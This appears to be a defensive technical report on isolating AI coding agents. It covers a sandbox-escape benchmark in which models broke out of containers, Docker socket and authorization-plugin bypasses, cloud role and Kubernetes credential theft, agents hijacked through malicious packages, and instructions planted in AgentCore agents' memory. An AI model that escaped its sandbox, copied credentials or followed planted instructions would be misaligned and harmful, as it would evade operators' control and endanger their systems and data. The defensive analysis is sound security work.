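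Many runs cost about a dollar each at the time, so an attacker could afford a large number of them. A company that starts thousands of short agent jobs from the same faulty configuration may also unintentionally give an agent that is inclined or instructed to escape thousands of chances to do so.

Most successful runs took fewer than 25 messages, so deleting the container within minutes would probably come too late to stop attacks on the easy weaknesses. It would interrupt some longer attempts, since more than a tenth of Opus 4.5's and GPT-5.2's successful runs took over 100 messages.

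### The 2026 update

Marchand and colleagues tested newer models and revised the paper within two months of publishing the benchmark. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, solved all 18 tasks at least once in five runs. Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier, had solved none of the five hardest tasks.

The two results are not strictly comparable, because the testers gave the newer models 100 million tokens a run, forty times the earlier budget. Some of the gain must come from the extra tokens. With more tokens, the newer models improved on the easy tasks at about the same rate as in the earlier test until they succeeded every time, but their average success rate on the hard tasks levelled off.

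Crashes account for much of that levelling-off. Mythos Preview failed 14 of its 90 runs, and in all 14 its escape attempt had made the sandbox stop responding. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed about a third of their runs, and 47% to 65% of those failures involved crashes. Marchand and colleagues scored every crash as a failure, reasoning that in a real deployment a crash would attract attention and end the agent's access.

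That makes sense for measuring escapes, but an operator would also have to deal with the crash. Of 75 crashes the testers identified in the longer runs, 18 disabled the virtual machine, not just the container. On a host that runs agents for several customers, a failed escape attempt that caused such a crash would stop everyone's work.

### Limits of the tests

SandboxEscapeBench measures whether a model can escape, not whether it would try to without being asked. Its instructions described each model as helping an ethical security company and allowed it to do anything necessary to complete the challenge. An agent doing an ordinary coding task has no such instruction, but an attacker who controls what the agent reads can supply one. In that case, the model's ability to escape matters more than whether it would try on its own.

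A successful run also ends when the model reads one file, which is not lasting access. In tasks with a socket or a privileged container, the model could have changed the host as easily as it read the file, so the difference is small. Other tasks involve a weakness that mainly allows reading, so a success would expose the host's secrets without necessarily changing the host.

Nobody monitored the simulated hosts, and the models did not have to hide their actions. A company that watches its machines might notice repeated failed attempts or a new privileged container and step in. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn against reading the models' success rates as the likelihood of a break-in at a defended company. In other respects the tests may understate the danger, because the agents had no web search and no memory between runs, and the software around the model was simple.

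The testers also planted every weakness, and each had a known exploit. This is a minor objection to the configuration tasks, since DarkMoon, PentAGI and ai-jail shipped with one of the mistakes in the benchmark. It matters more for the kernel tasks, which rely largely on flaws that Linux developers fixed years ago and that an up-to-date host would not have.

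## Ways to give an agent container tools without the host's socket

Coding agents mostly need the container daemon to build images and start services such as a test database. An operator can sometimes start these services before the agent begins, for example by running the database in a separate container and giving the sandbox only its address and password. The agent then needs no daemon for that job, and an attacker who takes over the agent gains access to one test database. This works only if the operator knows in advance which services the task will need. Otherwise, the operator can filter the agent's requests to the host's daemon, run that daemon with fewer rights, use tools that need no daemon, or give the sandbox a private daemon.

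### Filtering requests

A filtering proxy is a small program that connects to the real socket and gives the sandbox a substitute. It forwards only the requests on an allowlist. The simplest proxies check only a request's type and address, so an operator can allow reads and block changes. This suits monitoring programs and adds almost no delay. But copying files out of a container and displaying its settings, including passwords, both count as reads, so the operator needs to allow specific addresses rather than all reads.

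An agent that starts its own containers needs the "create container" request. A request for a harmless database and a request for a privileged container with the host's whole disk mounted go to the same address and differ only in their parameters, so the proxy has to check every parameter. Besides privileged mode and host mounts, it must look for added capabilities, direct access to devices, the host's network and a disabled system-call filter. Checking each request in isolation is not enough, because a container can also reach a host directory through a volume, a named storage area that the caller defined in an earlier request.

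A proxy that refuses every parameter the operator hasn't approved is safer than one that blocks only known bad ones. However, development tools set many parameters, and some of these tools will fail under a strict list. The proxy must also track which containers belong to the sandbox, or the agent could run commands in someone else's container.

A narrower service avoids this problem. The agent asks for "a test database" by name and the service writes the whole request itself, so nothing the agent supplies reaches the daemon. An attacker could start only the approved services, though perhaps many of them. The operator has to define each service, and ordinary Docker commands no longer work.

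### A check that attackers could skip

The daemon can also filter requests itself by sending each one to an authorization plugin and waiting for approval. This covers every caller, not only those that connect through a proxy. The Docker Desktop flaw of August 2025 would have bypassed a proxy because it let containers reach the daemon over an internal network address.

In March 2026 Docker's maintainers disclosed a flaw in this mechanism. According to their advisory, *CVE-2026-34040*, an attacker could craft a request that the daemon forwarded to the plugin without the request's body, which holds the parameters. Without those parameters, the plugin had no grounds to refuse the request and approved it, and the daemon then carried it out in full. A 2024 fix for a similar flaw had been incomplete. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, gives the new flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10. Docker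 Engine 29.3.1 fixes it.

Vladimir Tokarev of the security company Cyera, one of several people who found the flaw, told The Hacker News that the attack works against every authorization plugin. The maintainers said it affects plugins that inspect the request body, which seems more accurate, because a plugin can refuse all "create container" requests without reading the body. But an operator who wants the agent to create containers needs a plugin that inspects the body, since only the body separates a safe request from a dangerous one. Such a plugin would have been safe if it refused any "create container" request that arrived without a body.

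Cyera also warned that an agent could find the bypass without an attacker's help, for instance while debugging a cluster after the plugin denied it a file, though this was not a recorded incident. The maintainers rated the likelihood of exploitation as low. MITRE's *CVE-2026-34040* (2026) includes an April 1 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists no known exploitation but rates the technical impact as "total", because an attacker who succeeds gets root on the host.

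Proxies and plugins check requests that another program carries out, so the check fails whenever the two programs interpret a request differently. Docker's first defence against Copy Fail had the same weakness, because its system-call filter could not inspect requests that the kernel then performed.

### Running the daemon with fewer rights

In rootless mode, an ordinary user runs the daemon and its containers, so an attacker who controls the daemon gets only that user's rights. If the user is the developer, those rights include access to the whole home directory, as with Podman's rootless socket. An operator can reduce this exposure by running the daemon under an account used only for agents, with nothing valuable in its home directory. The attacker would then gain little beyond access to the other containers under that account.

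Rootless containers still share the host's kernel, and Copy Fail needed only an ordinary user's rights. Rootless mode also relies on user namespaces, and inside them an ordinary user holds capabilities that otherwise belong to root. This exposes more kernel code to attack, so some Linux distributions restrict user namespaces. Networking is usually slower because an extra program handles it without root, and memory limits work only if the operating system lets the user manage control groups.

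Docker can optionally map root inside a container to an ordinary user on the host. This user-namespace remapping helps if code breaks out of a container, because the code then has few rights on the host. Tokarev suggests it for operators who cannot go fully rootless. It helps much less when the agent can reach the socket, because the daemon still runs as root and lets a caller create a container without the remapping. Remapping also changes the apparent owner of files in a bind mount, so an agent may be unable to edit the project until someone corrects the permissions.

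### Building images without a daemon

Builders such as Buildah and kaniko can produce a container image without a daemon, because an image is a set of file archives with a settings file. The build's commands run inside the sandbox, so a malicious command gets roughly the access the agent already had. Some builders need the operator to loosen the sandbox's system-call filter, which reduces the security benefit.

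Finished images usually go to a registry, so the sandbox needs a registry login. An attacker with that login could replace an image that other machines will run. Builds are also slower without the host's cached results. An operator can provide a shared cache, but if sandboxes can write to it, one can leave tampered results for the next. These tools only build images, so an agent that needs a running database must get it another way.

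### Where gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker put the boundary

The options so far leave the agent's code on the host's kernel. gVisor, Kata Containers and Firecracker put something between the two.

gVisor, which Google developed, places its boundary at the system call. A program called the Sentry imitates the Linux kernel and handles most of the container's system calls itself, while a second program, the Gofer, passes file requests to the host, as *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes. When the Sentry needs the real kernel, it makes a small set of filtered calls. To reach the host through the kernel, an attacker would generally need a flaw in the Sentry and another in the part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can use. The isolation is weaker than a virtual machine's because some work still ends up in the host's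 kernel. gVisor also lacks some system calls, so it runs fewer programs than Docker does. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper proposing a lighter sandbox, singles out build tools as a source of trouble, which matters for coding agents.

Kata Containers runs each container in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The boundary is the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines and keeps them apart. Operators can keep using their usual container tools. According to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025), Kata uses more resources than Docker and starts more slowly.

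Firecracker creates and runs microVMs, and Kata can use it to do so. Its boundary is also the hypervisor, but it emulates only a few devices, which leaves less host code for an attacker inside the microVM to target. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes an agent sandbox that uses Firecracker because a microVM starts fast enough for every job to have its own, and because the host can expose only selected communication channels to it.

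Kata and Firecracker need the processor's virtualization features, which some rented cloud machines do not offer. They also need patching. In July 2026, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, that let a virtual machine gain root on its host. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Firecracker itself that let root inside the microVM crash the Firecracker process. Running code on the host required further conditions, such as a custom kernel or particular snapshot settings. Firecracker 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fixed the flaw.

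The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still treats hypervisor isolation as the minimum in the guidance that Marchand and colleagues cite. In August 2026 it published interim advice on AI agents. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes its scale for isolating an agent's computing, which runs from no separation from other work to dedicated hardware. The centre also warned that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in their own controls, and it recommended several layers of isolation with regular configuration checks. NVIDIA likewise advises using virtualization to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's.

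None of these boundaries helps if the operator forwards the host's socket through it, because the host's daemon would still carry out the agent's requests.

### A private daemon inside a microVM

Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running coding agents, gives each agent a microVM with its own Docker daemon. The agent can build images and start containers with ordinary commands, but according to Docker's *Isolation layers* it has no path to the host's daemon. A sibling container or a tampered image therefore stays inside the microVM and is deleted when the user removes the microVM. In Docker Desktop, by contrast, all the user's containers share one virtual machine.

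The agent can become root inside the microVM, and Docker relies on the hypervisor to protect the host rather than on limits inside it. Root access makes the agent far more useful, but allowing it leaves out a layer of protection that the NCSC's advice would favour. That layer would help against flaws such as the one in Firecracker, which only root inside the microVM could exploit.

What a compromised agent can still reach depends mainly on what the user shares. By default, the command that starts an agent mounts the current directory with write access. The agent can then change build files, editor settings and Git hooks, which are scripts that later run on the host with the developer's rights during actions such as committing code. `git diff` does not show changes to hooks, so Docker tells users to check them separately. A hard link inside the project can also expose a file outside it, because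 the link is a second name for the same file.

In clone mode the agent works on a private copy, and its edits reach the host only when the user fetches them. The agent can still read the original project, including password files that Git is set to ignore.

Docker Sandboxes also forwards the developer's SSH agent by default. The private keys stay on the host, but an attacker in the sandbox could use them through the SSH agent to log in to another server and add their own key there. Some MCP servers run on the host with the host's permissions, and those that start containers use the host's daemon.

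Agents can also share a folder of reusable instructions and scripts, through which one sandbox can influence another. Docker describes this folder as read-only by default in one passage and writable by default in another, so the setting is worth checking. Docker's *Architecture* says that stopping an agent does not delete its microVM, which lasts until someone removes it. A company that wants a fresh environment for every task has to arrange the removal itself.

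### What the isolation costs

*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports measurements from healthcare agents that ran under gVisor on Kubernetes and called models through Amazon Bedrock. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, at most 1% of the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model took to respond. It also added about 20 to 40% overhead to sequential file reads. That hardly affected agents that spent most of their time waiting for a model, but it would matter more to a coding agent compiling a large project.

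*Tracekit Box* gives Firecracker's start-up time as the low hundreds of milliseconds, which is about a tenth of one percent of a five-minute job. *Sandlock* considers a platform that isolates each piece of code separately, where a single Python call may take only 50 milliseconds. Starting a microVM for each call would take longer than the call itself. *Sandlock* aims to start in under 10 milliseconds, but it relies on features of the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could still defeat it.

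Each Docker sandbox needs its own virtual machine and daemon. Sandboxes do not share stored images, so disk use grows with each one added. Docker has described the performance as identical to running on the host, but its documentation mentions "higher resource overhead".

Compatibility varies even among sandboxes with similar designs. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 capability tests on five microVM sandboxes for Macs. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel passed 19 each, and the other three passed 12. SideKernel is the paper's own product, and its developers caution that the result covers only the obstacles they tested. Two of the lower-scoring products are mainly for programs that control agents, not for developers working at a command line.

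### Credentials and remaining reach

A microVM does not prevent misuse of a broad credential that the operator passes into it. If the sandbox holds a cloud key that can delete every database in an account, an attacker inside can send the deletion request over a permitted network connection, and the cloud provider will accept it because the key is valid. Docker's product can keep a model provider's key outside the microVM and add it to outgoing requests, but this does not protect a key that the user places inside or leaves in a readable project file.

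The table assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent, can use any credential in the sandbox, and can reach any network destination open to it.

| Option | What the attacker can still reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering proxy | Whatever the permitted requests allow, up to root on the host if "create container" is poorly checked | Tools fail when the proxy refuses their requests |
| Authorization plugin | The same, and root on the host if a flaw skips the check | The same, plus prompt patching of the daemon |
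| Service that starts approved containers | The approved services | The operator defines each one, and Docker commands do not work |
| Rootless daemon | The files and containers of the account that runs it, and the shared kernel | Slower networking and some missing features |
| User-namespace remapping | Root on the host if the agent can reach the socket, and otherwise the shared kernel | Problems with file ownership |
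| Builder without a daemon | Shared build stores and the shared kernel | Cannot supply running services, and builds are slower |
| gVisor without the host socket | Mounted files, and a small part of the host's kernel through the Sentry | Some programs fail, and file access is slower |
| Kata or Firecracker without the host socket | Mounted files, and the host if the hypervisor has a flaw | More memory and slower starts than a container |
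| Docker Sandboxes | Shared project files, the SSH agent, MCP servers on the host, and the host if the hypervisor has a flaw | A virtual machine and a daemon for each agent |

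## Cloud and cluster roles a sandbox inherits

Many sandboxes can access credentials that their operators never chose to give them and may not know about, because the machine they run on has a cloud role. A cloud role is a set of permissions at a cloud provider that a program can use through temporary credentials. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), an operator can attach a role to a rented machine so that nobody has to store a password on it. Programs on the machine fetch the role's credentials from the metadata service, a local network address that only that machine can reach.

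### How a container gets the machine's role

The metadata service returns credentials to any request that comes from the machine, without requiring a password. This was reasonable when one machine ran one application. But a container's network traffic usually leaves through the host, so the service cannot distinguish a container's requests from the host's and returns the same credentials to both. A container with no host socket, bind mounts or extra capabilities may therefore still have every permission in the host's role.

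An AWS role's temporary credentials are a few strings of text and an expiry time. A program signs its requests with them, and AWS checks the signature, the expiry time and the role's permissions. By default, AWS does not check where a request comes from, so anyone who copies the strings to another computer can use them until they expire, even if the sandbox and its host no longer exist. An operator can add a condition to the role that refuses requests from outside the company's network. This takes some care, because some AWS services make requests on a customer's behalf from elsewhere.

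A machine's role has to cover everything the machine does. In a Kubernetes cluster, for example, a node's role lets it join the cluster and download container images, which an agent's code has no reason to do. AWS's container services can give each workload its own role, so that two containers on one machine have different permissions and AWS's activity log shows which role each request used. The machine still keeps its own role, though operators sometimes assume that workload roles replace it. A container with a narrow role can therefore still get credentials for the host's broader role unless the operator also blocks its access to the host's metadata service.

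### The session token and the hop limit

AWS's original metadata service returned credentials in response to a single plain web request. Server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make a web application fetch an address of their choosing, could therefore expose those credentials. The second version, IMDSv2, requires a program to first request a session token, using a type of request that such flaws can seldom produce, and then include the token in each later request. The token lasts at most six hours, is separate from the role's credentials, and only gives access to the metadata service.

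This protects a program that an attacker can trick into fetching a web page, but it does little for an agent sandbox, where the attacker's code can make both requests itself. BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, found that code inside AWS's own agent microVMs could read the role's credentials even though the service required a token.

The hop limit is more useful for containers. Every network packet carries a counter that falls by one each time a machine forwards it, and the network discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. The operator can set the counter from 1 to 64 on the reply that carries the session token. At 1, the reply reaches programs on the host but is lost on the extra step into a container with its own network, so the container never gets a token.

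The limit does not affect a container that shares the host's network, or any container if the operator has left the original version of the service on, since that version needs no token. Some operators weaken the limit by raising it to 2 because a legitimate container needs the machine's role, and Amazon's current Linux images set it to 2 by default. An agent that can reach the container daemon can also start a sibling container on the host's network and fetch the credentials from there.

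### A five-minute sandbox with a 60-minute credential

Suppose an operator starts a sandbox with credentials valid for 60 minutes and deletes it after 5 minutes. If a malicious package copies the credentials to another computer during the job, the attacker can use them for 55 minutes after the sandbox is gone. Shortening the job barely helps, since the credentials would still be valid for 59 minutes after a one-minute job. Credentials from a machine's metadata service often last about six hours, so an attacker who copied fresh ones from a sandbox could use them for nearly that long after its deletion.

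The role's permissions determine what the attacker can do in 55 minutes. If the role can create users, the attacker can create one with an access key, which does not expire on AWS. If it can create keys for existing users, the attacker can get the same lasting access without adding a new name to the list of users. If it can create cloud functions (small programs that the provider runs on demand or on a schedule) and assign roles to them, the attacker can leave a function that receives new credentials each time it runs. In all these cases the original credentials still expire on time, but the attacker keeps access until someone finds and removes the addition.

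Now suppose the same job has a role that can only read and write files in one storage folder, which holds its input and results. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives a similar example of a role that can read and write files in one named storage area. The attacker still has 55 minutes, but can only read and replace files in that folder and cannot create anything that would extend the access. When the access ends, the attacker keeps any copied files, and any replaced files stay in the folder. This could matter a great deal if another system later runs a script from the folder. The operator can reduce the risk by making the input read-only and keeping older versions of the results.

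The credentials can also be shorter-lived. On AWS, a program can request a role session as short as 15 minutes, and the role's administrator sets the maximum at between 1 and 12 hours. The request can include a session policy, which can remove permissions for that session but cannot add any. A service outside the sandbox could use one general role for all jobs and give each job a 15-minute session limited to its own folder. Credentials stolen during a five-minute job would then keep working for 10 minutes after it ended. The role's maximum does not apply to credentials that AWS itself issues to a machine, so setting it to one hour does not shorten them.

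All these figures assume that the role cannot be used to obtain another. If it can, an attacker can switch to a second role and get a new session, which AWS limits to an hour. If the second role can switch again, the attacker can keep renewing access without creating a user or key.

### Revoking credentials early

AWS cannot recall temporary credentials after issuing them, but it checks a role's permissions at every request, so an administrator can make stolen credentials useless by changing the role. A button in the AWS console does this by adding a rule to the role that denies every action to sessions issued before that moment.

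The rule also stops legitimate programs that use the role, which fail until they get newer credentials. If jobs share one broad role, cutting it off interrupts all of them, so an administrator may hesitate while the attacker is working. Giving each job or customer a separate role limits the interruption. The rule does not block new sessions, so an attacker who still controls a sandbox on the machine can fetch new credentials unless the operator closes that route first.

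Revoking the sessions of one role does not affect users, keys or functions that the attacker created with that role, or sessions the attacker already obtained for other roles. The administrator has to look for these in the activity log. This all depends on someone noticing the theft within 55 minutes.

### Kubernetes tokens and the life of a pod

A Kubernetes cluster has a separate system of identities. It runs containers in pods, groups of one or more containers that share a network address. Each pod runs under a service account, an identity for software within the cluster. By default, Kubernetes puts a token for that account in a file inside the pod's containers, and the cluster's API server accepts requests that carry the token. Most agent sandboxes never need to contact the API server, and the operator can stop Kubernetes from adding the file.

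Older versions of Kubernetes created tokens that never expired, so a copy taken from a five-minute sandbox could work for years. Current versions bind each token to its pod. The API server checks that the pod still exists whenever it receives the token, and stops accepting the token about a minute after the pod's deletion takes effect. This avoids the 55-minute gap, at least for requests to the cluster. Expiry alone would be weak protection, because clusters by default extend these tokens to as long as a year so that older programs that never reload them keep working.

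Some tokens fall outside this protection. Administrators can still create the old, unlimited kind, and clusters that have been through several upgrades may contain some. Other systems may also accept a cluster's tokens after checking only the signature and expiry time, without checking that the pod still exists. AWS, for example, can exchange a pod's token for cloud role credentials. Those credentials have their own lifetime, so an attacker who makes the exchange before the pod is deleted can keep using the cloud session afterwards. Binding also does not help if an attacker obtains the cluster's signing key, which can be used to issue new tokens.

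### Why creating pods can mean controlling a node

The API server controls what each service account may do. Agent platforms commonly need an account that can create pods, since they start a pod for every task, and a coding agent may need the same permission to run a test database.

Permission to create pods includes choosing their settings, such as the service account and the secrets that Kubernetes places inside them. The Kubernetes documentation warns that anyone who can create pods in a namespace can therefore use any service account there and read the namespace's secrets. (A Kubernetes namespace is a named section of the cluster, unrelated to the kernel's namespaces.) If no rule forbids it, a pod's creator can also request a privileged pod or one that mounts the node's whole file system, and so take control of the node, much as they could through a mounted Docker socket.

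Unlike requests through the socket, requests for pods go through the API server. Kubernetes has built-in rules that reject privileged pods and host mounts, but an operator normally has to switch them on for each namespace. Without these rules, an attacker on the node can read the tokens of every pod running there, use the node's own cluster credentials, and fetch its cloud role from the metadata service. Stolen node credentials played a part in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

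An attacker with this permission can also get around the binding of tokens to pods. The permission often covers scheduled jobs, which create new pods at set times. A job left behind by a sandbox would keep creating pods, each with a valid token, after the sandbox's own token stopped working. It is safer to give the permission only to the service that launches sandboxes, and to run the sandboxes in a namespace with no other service accounts or secrets worth taking.

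### Role credentials inside AgentCore's code interpreter

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for AI agents, runs each agent in its own Firecracker microVM. It also offers a code interpreter, a separate microVM in which an agent can run the code it writes. The customer can attach a role to the interpreter, and a metadata service inside the microVM supplies the credentials. The sandbox has no shared host whose role it could accidentally inherit, so AgentCore shows how much risk remains when the isolation is good.

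The interpreter's "sandbox" network mode blocks access to the public internet. Researchers at Sonrai Security, a cloud security company, noticed that an interpreter in this mode could still read from Amazon's storage service, so it had to have credentials. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* reports that code in the interpreter could read them from the metadata service. AWS had a filter that rejected code containing the service's address, but the researchers evaded it easily. The credentials came back in the interpreter's output, and from outside they worked on AWS services that the interpreter itself could not reach. Network isolation had restricted the interpreter but not the role. (In separate research, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the mode also let data out through DNS.)

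AWS replied that this was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for the permissions they attach. It then published the credentials page cited above, which warns that "any code or actor running inside the VM can access these credentials", whatever the network mode. AWS is right that a program needs access to a role's credentials to use the role, unless something outside makes the requests. But a customer who chose the mode for its isolation could easily have assumed that it also confined the credentials.

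Credential theft is also hard to spot. Sonrai Security notes that AWS's activity log does not record use of the interpreter unless the customer turns that on, and that the log shows requests made with stolen credentials as coming from the interpreter. If the interpreter normally reads files from storage, an attacker's reads look normal.

### Two flaws in the package installer

In 2026 AWS fixed two flaws that could let an outsider run code in the interpreter. Both were in an AgentCore Python SDK function that lets an agent install packages in its session. The function inserted each package name into a command, so a specially written name could add other commands.

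Sergio Garcia of BeyondTrust found that the function checked names against an incomplete list of forbidden characters. In April, AWS replaced the list with a pattern that names had to match. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) recounts that the pattern accepted almost anything in one optional part of a name, and that Garcia got past it too. The July fix addresses the cause by making the system treat the whole name as text.

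| Flaw | Affected versions, according to AWS | Fixed in | AWS bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12530 | 1.1.3 up to, but not including, 1.6.1 | 1.6.1 | June 17, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-16796 | all before 1.18.1 | 1.18.1 | July 23, 2026 |

Smith gives a narrower range of affected versions for the later flaw, starting at 1.6.1, presumably because earlier versions had the other flaw anyway. Either way, customers should move to 1.18.1 or later. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) appeared about two months after the fix it announced.

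Infosecurity Magazine lists three conditions that BeyondTrust found necessary for the credentials to be exposed:

- Input that an attacker could influence had to reach the installation function.
- The application had to use a vulnerable version of the kit.
- The customer had to have created a custom interpreter with a role attached.

Firecracker's isolation held throughout. "We didn't need to break into anything," Garcia told Smith. AWS rated both flaws 7.3 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 8.4 on a newer one.

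An attacker who controls the code an agent runs gains little from these flaws, because that code can read the credentials directly. The flaws matter most for applications that let outsiders influence only the list of packages, for example through the dependency file of a project that the agent is asked to examine. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advised customers who could not upgrade against passing package names chosen by a model to the function. The advice is sound but awkward to follow, since much of the function's purpose is to let an agent choose its packages. The third condition is the easiest to remove, because an interpreter created without a role has no credentials to expose. However, AgentCore's Runtime, the component that hosts the agent, requires a role.

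### The starter toolkit's default role

The Runtime's role was the more serious problem. AWS offers a starter toolkit that sets up an agent and creates its role automatically. Unit 42 found that this role's permissions covered the resources of every AgentCore agent in the customer's account. An attacker who took over one agent could start the others, read or alter their stored conversations, and download any container image in the account. The attacker could also run code in any interpreter, and some interpreters might have more permissions than the agent because they have their own roles.

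Reading another agent's memory required its identifier, which is hard to guess. But the toolkit had stored the identifier in the agent's container image, which the same role could download. Each permission might have looked tolerable on its own, but together they let the role read another agent's memory.

Unit 42 reported this in November 2025. AWS added a warning to its documentation that the default roles were for development and testing, and told Unit 42 that the roles "should never be used in a production system". The toolkit continued to create them.

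Zenity Labs, the research arm of an agent security company, reported much the same problem to AWS in December 2025 and January 2026 and published its findings in October. It built a simple agent with a tool for making web requests. When asked in an ordinary chat, the agent fetched its own credentials and sent them to the researchers' server. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* traces this to the original metadata service, which needed no session token. On February 14, 2026, AgentCore switched to IMDSv2 only. That makes the credentials harder to get with a simple web tool, but no harder for an agent that can run commands.

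AWS took longer to change the role itself. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Zenity found the role's permissions unchanged on June 22 and much reduced on September 29. The newer role can no longer start other agents, read private conversations or fetch stored secrets. Roles that customers created before the change may still have the old permissions and are worth checking. AWS told reporters that the research described "expected and documented behavior". It did not dispute that the credentials could be read or that the role was broad, and its later changes suggest it saw room for improvement.

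The most lasting damage Zenity demonstrated was to the agents' long-term memory. The researchers wrote instructions into other agents' memory to check a web page the researchers controlled before every answer and follow the instructions there. Cornelißen points out that stolen credentials expire within hours, while the altered memory remains. The attacker would no longer need any cloud permissions, because the victim's agent would use its own to fetch the instructions.

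### Narrowing an agent's role

Developers often give a role broad permissions because they don't yet know what the agent will need. AWS has a tool that reads the activity log and drafts a policy from the permissions a role has used. The draft needs review, since it can leave out a rarely used permission or include one that the agent should never have used. AWS also recommends permission boundaries, which cap what a role can do even if someone later widens its ordinary permissions, and organisation-wide rules that forbid some actions for every agent. A rule against creating users and access keys would have prevented the worst outcome in the 60-minute example, whatever the job's role allowed.

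An operator who can define the agent's cloud operations in advance can remove the role from the interpreter. Sonrai Security suggests putting each operation in a small cloud function that accepts only certain parameters and letting the agent call it through a gateway. The function holds the permissions, so code in the sandbox can request the operation but has no credentials to copy.

Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes an AWS preview that gives each workload its own verifiable identity, even when several agents share a role. Administrators can use these identities in access rules and see in the log which agent made a request. The preview covers AgentCore and AWS's managed Kubernetes service. It should make it easier to cut off one compromised agent without stopping the others, but code that has taken over an agent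 can presumably still act under that agent's identity while the sandbox runs.

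## Secret stores, signing keys and credential brokers

A cloud role's temporary credentials expire within hours. Many other secrets that agents use, such as a model provider's API key or a database password, work until someone replaces them. Code in a sandbox can copy a secret after reading it once, so the damage depends on which secrets the operator allows into the sandbox and how long a copy keeps working.

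### How secrets get into a sandbox

Operators often pass a secret as an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. By default, every program it launches inherits its variables, so a key meant for the agent also reaches each test script and package installer the agent runs. The values can also end up in files that outlast the container. In 2025 Docker fixed two such leaks in Docker Desktop, including one that wrote running containers' variables to its log files.

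Secrets can also enter a sandbox by accident. On July 24, 2026, Docker Sandboxes added SSH access, a way to log in to a running sandbox. By default, SSH connections passed the developer's API keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub into the sandbox, though the product is otherwise designed to keep such keys out. Docker changed the default five days later.

A mounted configuration folder usually exposes more than one secret. Command-line tools save their logins in folders in the developer's home directory, and mounting these folders spares the agent from signing in again. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool, to collect credentials like these. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* explains that their script ran as soon as the package finished installing, looked for AI coding agents already on the machine and had them search for keys and password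 files. According to @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策*, a Japanese account of Docker's analysis, the attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make the victims' private repositories public, exposing more secrets that had never been on the victims' machines. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, counted 2,349 secrets from 1,079 compromised repositories.

An agent can leak a secret without any attacker. When a developer asks it to connect a program to an outside service, the agent may open the project's settings file to find the key names. The secret values then enter the model's context and can reappear in a test file or a commit. @IT cites a GitGuardian finding that code written with AI help leaks secrets at about twice the rate of other code.

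Kubernetes keeps sensitive values in objects called Secrets and delivers them to a pod as files or environment variables. Code in the container reads them as plain text. A self-managed cluster also stores them unencrypted unless an administrator turns encryption on. Secrets still give a pod narrower access than a mounted folder would, since the pod receives only the Secrets listed in its settings.

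A secret manager is a central service that stores secrets and releases them to callers whose role permits it. It encrypts the secrets, can log each read and can replace them on a schedule. These features give little protection if the role can read every secret in the store. A five-minute job that needs one test password can then also copy the company's payment keys, and the log will show only permitted reads. A policy that lists the individual secrets a role may read prevents this.

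Operators may also not know that a secret is in the sandbox. Daytona, which provides sandboxes for running AI-generated code, passed a customer's API credential into a sandbox process whenever the customer connected with Daytona's tools. Its default image let any user become root without a password, so code in the sandbox could read the credential from memory. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) states that a thief would have had all the permissions of the account that launched the sandbox, including access to the organisation's other sandboxes. Daytona fixed the problem within five hours of the report by removing the credential at a proxy before the request reached the sandbox. The company found no sign of theft but said that the use of stolen credentials would have looked like normal traffic in its logs, so it told affected customers to replace their keys.

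### How long a stolen secret stays useful

An expiring token does the least harm, because a stolen copy stops working by itself, like the 60-minute role credentials in the earlier example.

A long-lived key works until someone revokes it, and a thief may wait to use it. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University planted decoy keys in 300 container images and published them without advertising them. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that bots tried half of the first hundred AWS keys within 51 seconds and all of them within 15 minutes. Use of the OpenAI keys came in small bursts and then stopped for weeks. About a month after the last image went up, someone emptied one account in under a day. The researchers suspect that thieves test keys and then hold them until a buyer uses them.

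The speed comes from bots that watch public registries, so it is weak evidence of how quickly someone would use a key stolen from a private sandbox. The delay is more relevant, because it means an operator who sees no misuse in the week after a job cannot conclude that nobody copied the key. Narrow permissions did help in the experiment, as nobody ran up charges on the OpenAI and Anthropic keys that the researchers had restricted.

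Removing a leaked key from view does not disable it. According to IBTimes UK's *Docker Hub Images Leak Auth Keys*, the security company Flare found that about a quarter of developers who had leaked a secret in a public image removed it within 48 hours, but three-quarters of those left the key valid. Deleting a sandbox that held a key does not disable the key either.

A stolen signing key is worse than a stolen credential, because its holder can issue new credentials. Many services accept a token after checking its signature and expiry time, without asking the system that issued it. The token states the holder's name, permissions and expiry time, and the issuer computes its signature with the signing key. Anyone with that key can therefore create a token for any user, with any permissions and expiry time, and these services will accept it.

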